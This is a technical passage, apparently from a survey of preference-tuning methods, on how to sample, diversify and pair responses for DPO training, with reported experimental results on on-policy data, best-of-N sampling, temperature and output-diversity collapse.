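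Iterative DPO is a compromise in which the policy writes a large batch of responses, a judge labels them, the developer trains on the batch, and the improved policy writes the next one. Within a round, the data gradually becomes less on-policy. The light-shuffling result suggests that this is tolerable for a while, and Tajwar and colleagues also found that PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one. But PPO limits the influence of samples the policy has moved away from. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples does not, and with that method a second update on each sample helped but many more did harm. Iterative DPO also lacks PPO's correction, so its batches may not stay useful for as many updates as they would with PPO.

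More rounds also make the judge's task harder. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model became less accurate as online training went on, because the policy's responses grew less like those the preference model had learned from. The policy's performance, as measured by the larger model, eventually fell. A developer would see the judge's scores keep rising while an independent judge's scores level off or drop. New labels on the latest responses can bring a reward model up to date, but this requires another round of labelling.

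### PILAF and the choice of sampler

Even samples from the current policy are not ideal data for DPO. According to Han and colleagues, PILAF (Feng et al., 2025) changes how the policy generates responses during iterative or online training so that the gradient of the preference loss aligns with that of the true objective, the KL-penalised reward.

The mismatch comes from the logistic function, σ. The policy's implicit rewards predict a margin, m, for each pair. Optimising the true objective requires an update proportional to the error in m, averaged over pairs drawn from the current policy. DPO's update depends instead on the error in the predicted win probability. When the prediction is nearly right, this is the error in m multiplied by the slope of σ at m. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but 0.105 at a margin of 2, so DPO gives too little weight to pairs that the policy already separates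 clearly.

Sampling those pairs more often cancels the effect. The slope is 1 / (2 + e^m + e^(−m)), so the developer needs to draw each pair with a frequency proportional to

π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) · (2 + e^m + e^(−m))

The ratio of pairs with a margin of 2 to pairs with a margin of 0 is then about 2.4 times what it is under ordinary sampling.

The formula also shows how to do the sampling. The 2 in the brackets stands for pairs of ordinary responses from the policy. The other two terms stand for pairs in which one response comes from a version of the policy tilted towards high implicit reward and the other from a version tilted towards low implicit reward. Since the implicit reward is β log(π/π₀), these versions are easy to construct:

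π₊ ∝ π^(1+β) · π₀^(−β)  and  π₋ ∝ π^(1−β) · π₀^β

The first goes slightly further from the reference model than the current policy does, in the same direction, and the second goes slightly back towards the reference model. The policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so the scheme initially matches ordinary on-policy sampling and differs from it only as training changes the policy. The argument assumes that the predicted rewards are already close to the true ones.

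### Stronger models and mixed pools

A stronger model can supply answers that the policy would almost never write, such as a correct solution to a hard maths problem. The developer pays for the responses only once, but the stronger model's terms of use may forbid training on them. This approach also works only if a stronger model exists. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, adapted open-weight models for legal and other professional work. They avoided large-scale distillation (training on a stronger model's output), partly because a student model can rarely surpass its teacher.

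A pool of models gives more varied responses than a single strong model. The two responses in a pair also tend to differ more, which may reduce likelihood displacement. When Tajwar and colleagues used DPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on pairs it had written itself, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from different models, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They attribute this mainly to the greater difference between the responses in a pair, although the two trained models also differed in size.

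If several models write the responses, the policy may learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of what makes it good. Suppose a strong model writes 80 per cent of the chosen responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones, and always uses headings, while the other models in the pool never do. The reference model uses headings 10 per cent of the time. By the formula in the previous section, and if nothing else distinguishes the responses, the trained policy will use headings 64 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 97 per cent of the time at β = 0.5. This happens even if the judge was indifferent to headings and preferred the strong model for its accuracy. UltraFeedback mixed larger and smaller models from the same series to try to prevent such shortcuts.

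Shortcuts of this kind may be particularly harmful in safety training. *More is Less* (Wang et al., 2025) compared data from several models with data from the target model alone. The multi-model data improved general benchmark results but left the trained models more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The problem was worst when a stronger model such as GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the target model wrote the rejected one. A linear classifier could largely tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones in these pairs, so a policy could fit the labels using superficial differences without learning much about harm.

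This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Tang and colleagues that pairing the starting model with a better policy works well. Their better policy was the same model after 800 training steps, so its style was probably still close to the original. A different company's model differs in style as well as being better.

Self-generated data does not guarantee safe results either. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the model wrote its own pairs, and DPO still made it refuse less often. Developers working with safety data need to check how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones. They also need to measure refusals and resistance to jailbreaks directly, because general benchmarks can improve while safety gets worse.

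### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first

A common workaround for developers who have only off-policy pairs is to fine-tune the model on the chosen responses, then use the result as both the reference model and the starting point for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues recommended this in the original DPO paper for cases where the model that wrote the data isn't available. The extra stage requires one ordinary fine-tuning run and no new labels, and it makes the policy's responses more like those in the dataset.

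Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone tends to raise the probability of the rejected responses too, as Tajwar and colleagues found, presumably because the two share much of their wording and content. DPO then has to separate them, and it may lower the probability of the chosen responses that fine-tuning has just raised. The KL argument in the previous section predicts this fall if the fine-tuned model matches the distribution of the chosen responses. Tajwar and colleagues doubt that a real network matches it so closely, and they saw the probability fall in settings where the model clearly did not match it, so the argument can be only part of the explanation.

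The workaround doesn't make offline data equivalent to online data. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned their starting model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before the comparison, so their offline dataset was already close to what that model would write. This may be why they had trouble improving on it with other offline datasets. The online method still did better, because fine-tuning matches the data to the policy only at the start of training.

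### Where on-policy data falls short

On-policy sampling can only reinforce responses that the policy sometimes writes. If a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, eight samples will include at least one correct solution 94 per cent of the time. If it solves the problem 1 per cent of the time, they will include one only 8 per cent of the time. In the other 92 per cent, every pair consists of two wrong answers, and training can at best favour the less bad one.

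This is compatible with the finding that on-policy sampling helps most when the best responses are rare, because tasks differ in whether the policy can reach those responses through gradual improvement. In the task that rewarded short responses, a policy that wrote long answers could learn from slightly shorter ones, then write shorter ones still. A maths problem with a single right answer may not allow such gradual improvement if the judge looks only at the final result. A stronger model can then provide a solution that the policy is unlikely to find through further sampling.

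Training can also become unstable. In the average-length task, Tajwar and colleagues found that some runs with the freshest samples were erratic. Fresher samples brought no benefit there, so older ones were the safer choice. Sharp swings in reward between checkpoints suggest instability, and repeating a run with a different random seed helps to show whether a gain is real.

On-policy data needs good labels as much as any other data does. Yu and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that handles images and text, and trained it on pairs selected in two ways. The model started with an average score of 81.14 on three benchmarks of questions about diagrams, charts and scientific reasoning. Training on pairs selected by outcome lowered the average to 75.82, with losses on all three benchmarks. Training on pairs selected by a judge model, which scored the responses against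 a checklist written for each question, raised it from 81.14 to 82.69. The responses came from the same model in both cases, so on-policy sampling alone cannot explain the difference. The result narrows the conclusions from 2024, because those experiments compared sources of responses using a single kind of judge, and a weak selection rule can cancel the benefit of a good source.

### Mixing on-policy and offline data

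Because the sources fail in different ways, many developers combine them. The Tülu 3 team, which released a family of open models in 2024, built preference pairs using responses from a pool of other models and from their own fine-tuned model. In their ablations, which change one ingredient at a time, this mixture gave better DPO results than data from the other models alone.

Pan and colleagues used a similar procedure to test how much on-policy data is needed. They started with two offline versions of UltraFeedback, one with high-quality chosen responses and one with lower-quality ones. For 10 or 20 per cent of the prompts, they had the starting model write eight responses and used a reward model to pick the best. If it scored higher than the original chosen response, it became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one. Otherwise it replaced the rejected response. They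 trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO on each mixture and averaged the results over three runs.

| Chosen responses in the offline data | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K (school maths) | TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher quality | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Higher quality | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Higher quality | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
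| Lower quality | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Lower quality | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Lower quality | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Replacing a tenth of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points with the better offline data and by 1.9 points with the worse data. Replacing a fifth brought no further gain. With the better data, the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points. DPO on other models' responses alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 34.5, so offline data still accounted for most of the improvement on that benchmark.

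Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies good offline data but can't make up for poor chosen responses. Their experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the responses' source. The main text describes the new responses as rejected ones, but the published procedure also lets a new response become the chosen one, so some of the gain could come from better chosen responses rather than from using on-policy data. They also stopped at 20 per cent on-policy data, citing earlier reports that too much makes training unstable, so their results don't show at what point a larger share would begin to do harm.

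## Choosing how many candidates to sample and how varied to make them

After choosing a model to write the responses, a developer decides how many candidates, N, to sample for each prompt. N was four for UltraFeedback and the LLM-jp models, and eight in Pan and colleagues' mixing experiment. Most pipelines make the best candidate the chosen response, so a larger N gives better chosen responses. But a larger N also changes which responses the dataset compares, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this can cancel the benefit.

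### What a reward model learns from the best of N

Their analysis assumes that the judge always identifies the best candidate and that no two responses are equally good. Let F(y) be the probability that a random response from the sampling model is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. All N candidates are no better than y with probability F(y)^N, and all are strictly worse with probability F⁻(y)^N. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the cases in which y is the best candidate:

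P(best of N is y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

In the earlier example of A, B and C, A made up 19 per cent of the chosen responses when we took the better of two draws. If we take the best of eight draws (N = 8), A makes up 57 per cent, B 41 per cent and C 2 per cent.

Developers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates, either at random or by picking the worst. As noted earlier, the loss then has no finite optimum. Pukdee and colleagues therefore start with a simpler case, in which the rejected response is a separate draw from the sampling model. With unlimited data, the reward model learns

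r(y) = log [P(best of N is y) / P(y)] + constant

This is the logarithm of the ratio in Pan and colleagues' formula, and it ranks all responses correctly for any N. When both responses come from the same candidates and the reward model's scores are bounded, the learned margins approach those of the matching independent case as N grows.

A language model has so many possible responses that each one is very unlikely. P(best of N is y) is then close to N · F(y)^(N−1) · P(y), and the learned margin between two responses is

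(N − 1) · ln(F(y₁) / F(y₂))

For a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the 50th, this is (N − 1) · ln(0.9 / 0.5).

| N | Margin, 90th over 50th percentile | Margin, 99th over 90th percentile | Chosen response below 60th percentile | Both responses below 60th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 36% | 22% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.29 | 13% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.67 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
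| 16 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 0.03% | 0.02% |

A margin of 0.59 corresponds to a 64 per cent chance of preferring the better response, and a margin of 4.1 to a 98 per cent chance. Wider margins make the order easier to learn from limited data. An error of 1 in the reward model's estimate of the margin can reverse the order of a pair with a true margin of 0.59, but not one with a true margin of 4.1.

The last two columns show the drawback of a larger N. Among 10,000 pairs, about 2,200 compare two responses from the bottom 60 per cent when N is 2, but only about 100 do when N is 8. Almost every pair at N = 8 compares an excellent response with something else, so the training data contains little evidence about which of two middling responses is better. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity called connectivity, which is high if two reward functions that give similar margins on the training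 pairs must also give similar margins on the pairs that matter in use. Their bound on the reward model's error improves with the square of N but worsens as connectivity falls, and connectivity can fall exponentially with N.

### When a larger N is worth the cost

They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce, because each pair then has a wide margin. When generation is the bottleneck, they recommend a smaller N and more pairs.

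The first test used synthetic data with a known reward. With few pairs, reward models trained with a larger N were more accurate. With 8,192 pairs or more, an N of 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and with 131,072 pairs it beat an N of 8 by up to 10 points.

For a more realistic test, they took prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used an existing reward model as the judge. Training on 2,048 pairs with N at 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N at 2. The larger N needed a quarter as many pairs but twice as many responses (32,768 against 16,384). On this data, a small N eventually matched the accuracy of a large N but never exceeded it, possibly because the test pairs depended less on comparisons between middling responses.

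Whether a larger N saves labels depends on how the judge works. A person may be able to pick the best of 16 images at a glance. With long texts, the judge may have to compare two at a time, and finding the best of 16 then takes 15 comparisons, because every other candidate has to lose once. Pukdee and colleagues give the figure as log₂ N, or four, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, not the number of comparisons. At 15 comparisons per prompt, the 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 judgements, nearly four times the 8,192 needed for the ordinary pairs. The advice suits judges that can take in all the candidates at once, or reward models that score each one separately.

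The experiments also assume a judge without errors. A real judge overrates some responses, and the more candidates it compares, the more likely it is to pick an overrated one. The experiments measure only the accuracy of reward models, not the quality of policies trained with them or directly by DPO.

Increasing N widens every margin, whereas changing the mix of candidates can widen particular ones. In the table, the margin between the 99th and 90th percentiles is only 0.67 at an N of 8, because few sampled responses fall between them. Sampling more responses in that range moves the two further apart in the ranking and widens the margin. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by making responses in chosen quality bands more or less common, with N at 4. On a safety dataset, extra low-scoring responses raised the reward model's accuracy most, while extra high-scoring ones lowered it substantially.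 Extra high-scoring responses also did harm on school maths problems, where the sampling model was already strong. A reward model that has to recognise bad responses therefore learns less well from candidates that are all excellent.

### Temperature

The simplest way to vary the candidates is to raise the sampling temperature, T. At each step, the model raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and a temperature of 1.5 changes them to 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16. A long response contains hundreds of sampled tokens, so even a modest increase in temperature can add several unlikely ones.

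A few studies have varied the sampling temperature and then trained on the resulting pairs. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that temperature hardly changed the candidates' average reward, but that very low and very high temperatures both hurt the trained policy. At low temperatures, the candidates were so alike that the reward gap within each pair was small, and the policy learned too little. At high temperatures, the responses contained tokens that the policy would rarely write, which made the data less on-policy.

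*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) found a similar limit with three rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Lowering the temperature to about 0.9 improved the AlpacaEval 2 score, apparently because the rejected responses became harder to tell from the chosen ones. Below 0.9, the responses in each pair were nearly identical and performance dropped. The threshold differed between models, so developers can't assume that another team's setting will suit their own model.

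Temperature also affects how many distinct candidates a developer gets. *Macro* (2026) trains models by DPO to rewrite a text so that a model's prediction about it changes, sampling ten candidates per input. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 made the candidates steadily more distinct, but did not consistently change how often they succeeded. At 1.1, the temperature used in the main experiments, Qwen3-4B produced an average of 8.1 distinct candidates for inputs with at least one success and 4.5 for inputs with none. Sampling more from the same model is therefore least productive on inputs where no candidate has succeeded.

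There is more evidence about repeated sampling without any training afterwards. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) measured coverage, the number of different useful results a model produced over several attempts. In molecule design, for example, two valid molecules with the same core structure counted as one result. They compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 for four models on five tasks, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The higher temperature improved coverage in 38 of the 40 comparisons, but in 25 of those 38 it also lowered the quality of a single response.

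Mixing temperatures seems to add little. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) calculated the best possible mixture for coding, maths and reasoning questions, counting a question as solved if any sample was correct. The mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10 per cent at at least some sample counts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature for each sample count.

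These results only partly carry over to preference data. When a test counts any correct answer as a success, the wrong answers don't affect the score, and the result is only useful if a checker can recognise the right one. With preference data, a judge has to find the good candidate, and the rejected response has to be useful too. A garbled response sampled at high temperature teaches the policy little beyond avoiding garbled text. The studies of repeated sampling are a reason to try a higher temperature when good responses are rare, but the DPO experiments are a better guide to how high to set it.

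### Varying the plan, the prompt or the model

Sampling temperature applies equally to all tokens, although a few early choices largely determine what a response is about. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), the model first samples an intent for its response at a high temperature, then writes the response at a lower one. In DPO instruction-tuning experiments, this gave higher rewards than a single temperature at every level of diversity, and more than 25 per cent higher at some of the highest levels. On another benchmark, using separate temperatures made no difference.

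In *InCo-DPO*, a stronger model writes the beginning of the response and the policy completes it, so most of the text remains on-policy. Openings of two to ten tokens gave the best results.

Varying the instructions can also produce different responses. Cui and colleagues, for example, put different principles in the system prompts for UltraFeedback. Asking for variety is less reliable. Le Bronnec and Yokota showed models their earlier attempts and told them not to repeat themselves. Compared with the same number of independent attempts, average coverage rose by 16 per cent in molecule design and 8 per cent in searching for evidence, but fell by 8 per cent in medical diagnosis and 12 per cent in repairing software. Counting different wordings would not have revealed these failures, because the study's measures of surface variety were often higher in settings with poor coverage.

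A developer who wants to learn how people's preferences differ needs candidates that vary in substance as well as wording. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), several training methods fail to learn such differences from existing datasets because the candidates are too similar. If all four answers to a political question take the same position, the labels cannot show that a labeller holds a different one. The paper proposes negatively correlated sampling, in which including one response makes similar responses less likely to be included, and uses it to build a multilingual dataset called Community Alignment.

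Sampling from several models makes the candidates differ in ways that no temperature setting would produce, but it risks teaching the policy to recognise which model wrote a response. This can be harmful in safety tuning.

### Why preference tuning narrows a model's outputs

All these methods counteract the tendency of preference tuning to make a model's responses more alike. This loss of variety can compound in iterative training, because each round's narrower policy generates the candidates for the next.

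Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the narrowing to the KL penalty. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer one response and 20 per cent prefer another, and the reference model writes both equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is ln 4. The best policy under the KL penalty therefore has odds of

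e^(ln 4 / β) = 4^(1/β)

in favour of the majority's choice. With β at 1, the policy writes that response 80 per cent of the time, in proportion to its support. With β at 0.5 the figure is 94 per cent, and with β at 0.1 the odds are about a million to one. Even a 60–40 split becomes 98–2 with β at 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to a choice between two synonyms or two ways of solving a geometry problem. More varied candidates don't change the exponent, so they can't prevent this on their own.

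A larger β would preserve more variety, but it would also keep the policy closer to the reference model in every other respect. The KL penalty contains two terms that a developer may want to control separately. One discourages responses that the reference model finds unlikely, and the other, the entropy, encourages the policy to spread its probability over many responses. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy its own coefficient, α:

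average reward + α · entropy(π) − β · cross-entropy(π, π₀)

When α equals β, this is the usual objective. In the 80–20 example, the odds are now 4^(1/α), regardless of β. Setting α to 1 restores the 80–20 split, but a smaller increase can still leave the odds very uneven. If α and β both start at 0.1, doubling α to 0.2 leaves odds of 1,024 to one.

The ratio α/β works like a temperature that applies to whole responses instead of single tokens, so it keeps the most preferred responses the most likely. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor. The DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 gave more varied stories, but some degenerated into non-words. Soft Preference Learning with α at twice β gave similar variety with much less loss of quality,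 and it solved more of the hard maths problems when the model had many attempts. Quality still fell when α was very high. One likely reason is that some minority labels are mistakes, in which case favouring the majority corrects them.

Part of the measured loss of diversity comes from removing bad responses, which training is meant to do. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to separate this from narrowing among correct responses. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with a checkpoint released after each training stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning, both among all of them and among only the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, about 83 per cent of the lost diversity came from narrowing among correct responses. The share was 57 to 64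 per cent in maths and under 10 per cent on one of the two coding tests. On school maths problems, the 16 final answers contained only about 1.3 distinct meanings, so drawing 16 candidates from such a model gives a judge hardly more choice than drawing one.

### Whether varied data prevent the narrowing

Olmo 3 also provides some evidence on the role of the data. During supervised fine-tuning, its Think models learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, while its Instruct models learned from a broader set of sources. The percentages below are relative to the base model's diversity and averaged over 15 tasks.

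| Models | Change in fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The models trained on broader data lost less diversity in fine-tuning, but DPO then removed more, and both families finished at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data affect when and how abruptly diversity disappears, and that raising the final level probably requires changing the training objective. They compared existing models and did not run a controlled experiment. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and had different preference pairs, so the similar final levels could have other causes.

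Training on a dataset with a single strong source can reduce the variety of outputs much more than training on ordinary preference data. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and then news articles. They scored diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning between 16 summaries of the same text. The score was 0.46 after fine-tuning on human summaries of Reddit posts, and DPO on human preferences between such summaries lowered it to 0.24.

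The team then built pairs for the news articles without human labels. A larger teacher model wrote every chosen response, and the dataset's original summary was always the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised the model's win rate on news articles from 58.1 to 78.5 per cent, but its diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08. About 10 per cent of its summaries followed a template beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2 per cent of human summaries. The teacher used the template almost as often. The judge, GPT-5-nano, still preferred the formulaic summaries, so checking only the win rate would have missed the change. Online reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same synthetic pairs kept diversity at 0.22 to 0.25, possibly because the policy learned from its own samples instead of copying the teacher's.

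Choosing pairs for diversity works better than relying on varied sources to preserve it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss and changes only which candidates go into a pair. A reward model scores all the candidates, and a threshold, ρ, defines a good pool and a bad pool. If the scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and ρ is 30 per cent, the good pool contains everything from 0.17 up and the bad pool everything from 0.13 down. The chosen response is the most unusual one in the good pool, and the rejected response is the most typical one in the bad pool. With ρ at zero, the method pairs the best candidate with the worst.

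Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model named more than 10 per cent of its characters Astrid. Every correctly formatted answer counted as equally good, so the researchers' main preference pairs favoured rare answers over common ones. They then generated 10,000 people with each model and measured what share of the values in valid answers were unique. The share was 24 per cent for the original model, 20 per cent after DPO and about 45 per cent with their method. When they trained on fresh samples, the share fell to 9 per cent with DPO and rose to as much as 54 per cent with their method.

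The fall from 24 to 20 per cent is misleading, because fewer than half of the original model's answers were valid and repetition becomes more common as a sample grows. The original model produced about 1,100 different values per attribute, and the DPO model produced about 2,000. Online DPO did lose variety, producing only about 850 different values per attribute from nearly 10,000 valid answers.

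A second experiment used a task with no simple test of whether an output was valid. The trained models wrote five keywords for a story title, the original Llama model turned the keywords into a paragraph, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the paragraph.

| Training of the keyword model | Different words across 16 stories | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
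| Diverse pairs, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| Diverse pairs, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| Diverse pairs, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

A higher ρ admits weaker responses to the good pool, so variety rises and the score falls. ArmoRM also selected the training pairs, so the trade-off might look different under an independent judge. Length can also distort the selection, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. The least probable response therefore tends to be a long one unless the developer adjusts for length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) includes this adjustment in its method for selecting diverse pairs.

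Data selection alone raised diversity above the starting model's level on these short creative tasks, although the Olmo 3 comparison might suggest otherwise. It did so by changing the criterion for preferring one response over another. In the character experiment, the chosen response was often rarer than the rejected one but no better. That is acceptable when many answers are equally good, but when a question has one correct answer, the same rule could favour an unusual mistake that the reward model missed.

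## Choosing which two responses to pair

Suppose a judge has scored four candidates for a prompt at 9, 7, 5 and 2 out of 10. Pairing 9 with 7 gives an excellent chosen response but a narrow quality gap. Pairing 5 with 2 gives a wider gap but a mediocre chosen response. Most developers would pair 9 with 2, which has both the best chosen response and the widest gap. (Selecting pairs before any scores or labels exist is a separate problem, covered under labelling budgets.)

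Researchers disagree about which matters more, the quality of the chosen response or the gap in quality between the two responses. The answer affects the cost of a dataset, because a developer needs strong models or many samples if the chosen response's quality matters more, while two weak models may be enough if the gap does. The two effects are hard to separate, because a better chosen response also widens the gap unless the rejected response improves by as much.

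### The best and worst of many samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the usual choice, which is to pair the best and worst answers to each prompt. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one fine-tuned by the team and one instruction-tuned by the developer. Each model answered UltraFeedback prompts, the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers, and the team trained the model on the resulting pairs by DPO. With five samples per prompt, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.75 to 45.23 per cent. The score rose to 46.88 with 20 samples, but was only 42.98 with 60 and 42.01 with 400. The other three models did not improve steadily with more samples either.

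The team then tried other pairings. For each prompt, they took 200 responses and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses can be paired in 21 ways, so training each of the four models on every pairing produced 84 policies. None did worse than its starting model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the response two standard deviations above the mean with the one two below the mean gave 48.18 per cent, while pairing the same chosen response with one only a standard deviation below it gave 34.63 per cent.

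They repeated some of the pairings with 400 samples per prompt. The table shows the length-controlled scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.42 | – |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| At the mean | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.09 | 50.71 |
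| Worst of 400 | 42.01 | 39.35 |

Within each column the chosen response stays the same, so only the rejected response and the gap change. A narrow gap lowers the score a lot, but once the rejected response is at the mean or lower, widening the gap adds at most a few points. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The drop in the last row is more surprising. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the worst of 400 responses would be about three standard deviations below the mean, and only one standard deviation below the response in the row above. Yet using the worst response instead lowers the result by 7 to 11 points. The worst response is probably different in kind, perhaps because it breaks off or repeats itself, and learning to avoid such text does little to improve ordinary answers.

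Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. They tracked training loss on six datasets, and the one that paired the best response with the worst reached the lowest loss but did not produce the best policy. They also argue that a very wide gap in reward saturates the loss, leaving little to learn from. But DPO margins start at zero however far apart the reward model's scores are, so the loss can saturate only later, if the policy quickly learns to separate the two responses.

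In practice, the team takes the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. With this method, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. With a second reward model, scores improved similarly before levelling off. The team uses the worst of five to approximate the response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the table suggests that this makes little difference.

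The benefit of so many samples is modest. Pairing the best of 400 with the response two standard deviations below the mean gave 49.1 per cent, while an earlier team had reported 48.2 per cent for DPO on the same model with five samples. Going from 5 to 200 samples also had little effect on benchmarks with known answers, where the GSM8K score rose from 76.88 to 77.26 and the TruthfulQA score fell from 40.64 to 39.66.

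### Learning from two weak models

In the most successful of these pairings, the chosen response was one of the policy's better answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested chosen responses that were no better than what the policy could already write. They hypothesise that a model can surpass the quality of the chosen responses as long as these are better than the rejected ones, even when supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone would make the model worse.

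Geng and colleagues ran their main experiment on the Tülu 3 SFT model, which has 8 billion parameters and averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. In the original Tülu 3 recipe, models with up to 72 billion parameters wrote responses and GPT-4o scored them, at a cost of about $10,000. Their version kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, an open model that averaged 57.5, and every rejected response from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of that model. No judge evaluated the pairs. DPO on this data raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. GPT-4o had rated the original chosen responses higher, at 4.44 out of 5 against 3.98, but their higher quality had no visible benefit.

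The average is slightly misleading, because one of the 11 benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, rose from 12.2 to 36.1 and accounts for over a third of the total gain. But the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.2 to 42.6, and most of the other benchmarks improved.

Chosen responses helped even when they came from a clearly weaker model. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged 45.8, but training the Tülu model to prefer its answers to those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model raised the Tülu model's average to 59.3. In a smaller experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, which raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. From the same baseline, fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The fall after the reversal suggests that it matters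 which of the two models supplies the chosen responses, although the differences are small.

DPO can amplify a difference between paired responses far beyond anything in the data, which is useful if the difference is accuracy and harmful if it is formatting. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. After DPO training to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading responses instead reduced the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs with three headings in each response left it almost unchanged, at 6.1.

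### Why weak pairs can teach a stronger model

Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's optimum explains this result, although they conclude from their theory that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. Suppose a policy writes a good answer 50 per cent of the time, a middling one 30 per cent and a poor one 20 per cent. The chosen responses come from a weaker model, with rates of 30, 30 and 40 per cent, and the rejected ones from a still weaker model, with rates of 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The ratios of chosen to rejected frequency are 3, 1 and 0.67. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes the good answer 78 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses would instead lower the policy's rate of good answers from 50 towards 30 per cent.

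Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a high-dimensional vector and gives an input one of two labels, depending on which side of a boundary the input falls. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true one. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's.

When the teachers agree, the pair has no effect on the student. When they disagree, the student moves, and averaged over all inputs it moves in the direction of

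better teacher's vector − weaker teacher's vector

with both vectors scaled to length one. The better teacher's vector points closer to the true direction, so the difference has a positive component along it. This is the case even if the student is already more accurate than both teachers.

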